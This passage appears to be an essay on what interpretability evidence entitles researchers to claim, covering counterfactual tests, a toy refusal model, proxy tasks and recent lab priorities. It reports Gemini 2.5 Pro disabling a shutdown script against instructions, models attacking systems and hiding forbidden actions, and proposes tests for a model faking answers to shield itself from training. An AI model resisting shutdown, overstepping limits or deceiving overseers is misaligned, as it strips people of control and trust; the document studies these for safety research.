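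Researchers could test whether a thought that the model wrote and then dismissed affected its answer. Using the same version of the model, they could return to the point just before the thought appears, delete the thought and its dismissal, and let the model continue many times. They could then compare the answers with those from runs that keep both. If the expected answer became much rarer, the written thought made a difference. If the answers didn't change, the model might still have been responding to the same consideration without writing it down, so this test could miss the reason.

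A better test would change the fact that makes the reason apply. The thought gives the model a reason to choose the expected answer only if its answer will affect its training. Researchers could keep the question and the expected answer the same and vary what the prompt says will happen next. Three possible motives lead to different predictions:

| What the prompt says | Protecting its honesty from training | Wanting a high score | Habit of giving expected answers |
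|---|---|---|---|
| A grader will reward the expected answer, and training will use the score | Expected answer | Expected answer | Expected answer |
| A grader will reward the expected answer, but training won't use the score | Its own answer | Expected answer | Expected answer |
| Nobody will score the answer | Its own answer | Its own answer | Expected answer |

The comparison between the first two rows matters most, because the model's answers should change between them only if it has the first motive. Suppose the model gave the expected answer in 90% of runs when training would use the score and in 40% when it would not. The lower bound used for drug trials then implies that the prospect of training was necessary for at least (0.9 − 0.4) / 0.9, or about 56%, of the expected answers in the first group. If the developers had saved the random draws from the original run, they could also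 replay them with the altered prompt to see what the model would have written in that run.

The model might not believe what the prompt says about training, in which case its answers could stay the same even if the reason mattered. Researchers would need to check this, for example by asking the model what it expects to happen to its score. A second motive could also act as a backup, like the second assassin. To rule that out, they would have to remove the reward for the expected answer and the prospect of training, both separately and together.

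## What does an interpretability finding entitle researchers to claim?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers often claim more than their evidence supports, and that such findings may then not hold for new inputs. They want each claim to name the quantity measured, the interventions used and the explanations the evidence cannot tell apart. Suppose researchers told a model that training would not use its score, and it then gave the expected answer much less often. The quantity is the difference between two frequencies, and the intervention is a change to the prompt. The researchers could report only that a sentence about training changed how often the model gave one answer, or they could report that the model had been protecting its honesty. One explanation still open is that the model has no concern for its honesty and has just learned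 to give the expected answer when a prompt says that training will use its score.

### Three questions about refusal

The main example in the paper is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Joshi and colleagues ask what researchers could learn about it on each rung of Pearl's causal ladder. An invented model with two activations makes the answers easy to calculate. Let *h*₁ be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let *h*₂ be 1 if it is rude and 0 if it is polite. The model computes

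*r* = *h*₁ + 2*h*₂

and refuses if *r* is at least 2.

| Request | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *r* | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and rude | 1 | 1 | 3 | Refuses |
| Harmful and polite | 1 | 0 | 1 | Answers |
| Harmless and rude | 0 | 1 | 2 | Refuses |
| Harmless and polite | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |

Suppose the researchers have collected only rude harmful requests and polite harmless ones. In this sample, *h*₁ is 1 whenever the model refuses and 0 whenever it answers, so a simple classifier could predict every refusal from *h*₁. According to Joshi and colleagues, this association supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the activations, but not the claim that the model uses them to decide whether to refuse. In the invented model, setting *h*₁ to 0 on a refused request lowers *r* from 3 to 2, but the model still refuses.

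A simple classifier could read parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy. But Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which how easily a property could be read from the activations was not correlated with how much the model's task depended on it.

Next, the researchers take the average difference between the activations for their two kinds of request, which is (1, 1), and add it to the activations for a polite harmless request. This intervention, called steering, raises *r* from 0 to 3, and the model refuses. The result shows that the change causes refusal on the requests they tested, but it doesn't show that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the same change will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

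A counterfactual question concerns a particular run, and its answer can differ between runs. In one run, someone sends a polite harmful request, and the model answers it because *r* is only 1. Raising *h*₁ by 1 would have raised *r* to 2 and made the model refuse. With a polite harmless request, the same increase brings *r* only to 1, and the model still answers.

### Checking a counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims about language models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This is puzzling, because a single addition was enough to verify the counterfactual claim above.

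Some researchers argue that a counterfactual requires all three of Pearl's steps: inferring the background factors, changing a value while holding those factors fixed, and computing the result. Activation patching changes a value, but they think it lacks the causal model needed to infer the background factors and hold them fixed. For example, when a model answers that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, they ask what else determined the answer besides the recorded activations.

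Researchers who want to explain why a language model gave "Paris" a high probability have the input and the weights, which together determined it. The network's code is a causal model of the run because it specifies everything that follows from a changed activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as deterministic functions on which experiments are "perfectly reproducible". This is right apart from small differences in rounding. Repeating a saved run with one activation changed therefore shows what would have happened, including the exact word the model would have produced if researchers also saved the random draws.

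The average effect of an intervention can hide the counterfactuals for individual cases. Researchers often report the average effect of a patch over many prompts. If a patch turns ten refusals into answers and ten answers into refusals, the average change is zero, although the patch affected twenty runs. Unlike doctors running a drug trial, researchers who patch a network have the results with and without the patch for every case, so they can avoid this problem by reporting both.

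### Activations and concepts

The difficulty returns when the question contains a human concept. Take the rude harmful request that the model refused with *r* = 3. Would the model still have refused if it had not recognised the request as harmful? Here are two ways to find out:

- Set *h*₁ to 0. Then *r* = 0 + 2 = 2, and the model still refuses.
- Subtract (1, 1), the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in the researchers' collection. Then *r* = 0, and the model answers.

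Both calculations are exact. They disagree because every harmful request in the collection was also rude, so the collection can't show which change removes only the recognition of harm. Readers of this example know that *h*₁ stands for harm, but real activations come without labels.

Joshi and colleagues' statement is more plausible if it concerns concepts. "Controlled supervision" could then mean examples in which one concept changes while the others stay the same. They argue that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those data won't recover them separately. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. For the invented model, researchers would need only a few polite harmful requests. The model would answer them, which would show the researchers that rudeness had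 been causing the refusals.

These researchers don't know the counterfactual about harm, but they have weak access to it. It would be hidden only if no available examples could separate the concepts, or if "recognising harm" had no definite meaning for this network. In the second case, the question would have no definite answer, like the question of what would have happened if a particular raven had been a kitten.

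Putting activations into words raises the same problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or interpretable, although they became more informative as training went on. In principle, the two copies could learn wording that allows accurate rebuilding but misleads a human reader.

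The method was still useful in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested when it had not said so, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these descriptions with independent methods. Checking them this way seems right, because a description alone gives researchers a reason to run a test but doesn't entitle them to say what the model believed.

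### An explanation that nobody can follow

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic about what researchers can extract from a trained network. They hold that the network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the calculations that lead from its inputs to its outputs. They argue that a network can do well on new inputs only if it has picked up regularities from its training data, and that those regularities give it an internal structure to discover. They call the ideal account of this structure the "ur-explanation". They count a researcher's explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own at each layer.

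Researchers can't conclude that an explanation describes how a network works just because it matches the network's outputs. Suppose one program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another calculates 100 × 101 / 2. Both give 5,050, but only the first keeps a running total. If a network kept a running total, the formula would predict its answer but misdescribe how the network reached it.

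This definition requires a way to compare steps stated in human terms with lists of activations. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of interpretations of one small network, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has only one ur-explanation. Even if they are right, researchers may not be able to tell which candidate interpretation matches it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation of a network. Roughly, these are:

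1. It is model-level, so it explains the network itself and not the larger system that uses it.
2. It is ontic, so it refers to things that really exist in the network.
3. It is causal-mechanistic, so it traces how causes lead step by step to the output.
4. It is falsifiable, so experiments could prove it wrong.

None of these four conditions requires anyone to understand the explanation, so by this standard an explanation can be valid even if no one does. A record of every multiplication in a network would seem to satisfy all four, and its steps would match the network's exactly, although nobody could follow it. This agrees with Craver's ontic view and with the distinction between a correct explanation and one that somebody understands.

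Ayonrinde and Jaburi think an explanation should not only be valid but also compress what it explains, as an equation and a starting position can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is smaller than the original document but no easier to understand. They also accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour and a regulator who wants to know why it occurred might prefer different accounts of the same calculation, and both could be correct.

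A companion paper by the same two researchers compares explanations by their virtues, such as simplicity, breadth and reliance on general principles. On this view, laws can improve an explanation but are not required, as they were for Hempel. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), by Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, argues that the field needs philosophers as ongoing partners to help clarify its concepts and refine its methods. The invented refusal model gives this some support, because whether it "represents harm" depends partly on what "represents" means, and another patching experiment would not settle that. Still, a researcher who wanted to know whether the model was safe would learn more by sending it a polite harmful request than by clarifying the term.

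Mechanistic interpretability also depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and say that the field is intractable without it. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers some evidence for it. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied an image network whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change to the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

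That is encouraging, but researchers can know what each neuron responds to without knowing why a network gave a particular answer. Another reason for caution is that descriptions of features also scored well in random networks.

### Judging methods by their usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely given up its earlier aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) recommends judging research by "proxy tasks" instead. A proxy task is one that researchers can measure now, chosen because success would be evidence of progress towards an important goal, such as catching a model that deceives its developers.

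The change came partly from their experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 on these, and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders could rebuild activations from a small number of features. They learned little from better scores about what the features were good for, and more from testing them in practice. They had predicted that classifiers built on the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. They then reduced their work on the method, though they still consider it useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

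The team also prefers simple methods where these work. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told while solving maths problems that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read its reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction mattered more, and added that shutdown took absolute precedence, after which it always complied.

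This is good evidence that the wording of the instruction made a difference, and the team got it without needing access to activations. "Gemini was simply confused" is a stronger claim. The new instruction was both clearer and more forceful, so a model that had understood the first instruction but prioritised the maths might also have complied with the second.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task means little unless it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail on the real goal. Nanda and colleagues recognise this danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now", which could do very well on a test and miss every strategic lie. The two groups disagree mostly about how to guard against this. Nanda and colleagues recommend looking repeatedly for ways in which the task and the goal could diverge,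 while Joshi and colleagues want researchers to work out beforehand which assumptions would have to hold.

Other critics worry that a focus on usefulness will crowd out other research. One reader replied to the DeepMind post that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but expect too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that methods that look inside a model have to compete with methods that don't and that need fewer resources, so the methods that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model.

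An explanation can be useful without being true, as the barometer example shows, but some useful tests depend on getting the causes right. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and looking at individual neurons helped to show how. A developer who looked only at the model's answers might have thought the knowledge was gone and misjudged what the model could do if someone restored it.

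### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of networks. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and new research that describes what models are doing at other levels of abstraction.

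One reason is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey also mentions investigations into incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led it to act.

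Anthropic's shift to putting usefulness first doesn't make causal explanation less important. An investigator who asks why a model attacked a particular system is asking what the model would have done on that occasion if something had been different. The investigator also has to explain the result to the public, so a correct account that no one could follow would be of little use.

### One finding in three wordings

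Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers' wording goes beyond their evidence. They had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers by the rung the method could reach and the rung the wording suggested. For roughly half of the claims, wording such as "encodes" or "the circuit" could suggest a higher rung than the method could reach. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction.

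The comparison depends on how one classifies such phrases. Joshi and colleagues treat "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim, but they also say in the same paper that a circuit's uniqueness is not a question of rungs. Researchers have to rule out other circuits to establish uniqueness. Some of the claims may therefore go beyond their evidence in a different way from the one the study counted.

A preliminary finding in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows how much can depend on wording. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions that researchers gave it. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Accuracy rose to 93% when they then steered against a single feature they had labelled a refusal feature.

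A newspaper might report that "Claude knows the right answer but withholds it from dangerous people." Steering one feature in one model can't establish any of the three things this implies: that the model still represents the right answer when it gives the wrong one, that it gives the wrong one because of its assessment of the user, and that Claude models in general do this, whatever the question.

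Anthropic made a narrower claim, roughly that "a single refusal feature is responsible for the wrong answers." The steering result supports this, as does the researchers' finding that the feature interacts with features that detect harm and that together they make the model pay less attention to the correct answer. But "responsible" implies that the feature's normal activity caused the errors, and steering can do more than cancel that activity. If the feature normally had a value of 3, subtracting 5 would leave it at −2, which might push the model towards the right answer through an effect that is absent from ordinary runs. A better test would set the feature to the value it had before anyone mentioned harm. "Single" also needs evidence that steering other features would not have worked as well, and "refusal" is a human label that may not fit everything the feature does.

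The steering result by itself supports a claim closer to this: "On 129 two-choice questions with a stated intention to do harm, steering against one feature raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 48.1% to 93%, and other features might have the same effect." This wording specifies the quantity measured, the intervention and an alternative that remains open. The claim is still stronger than it looks, because it implies counterfactuals about particular answers. The model answered 62 questions correctly without steering and 120 with it. So of the 67 questions it got wrong without steering, it would have answered at least 58 correctly if the researchers had steered against that feature.
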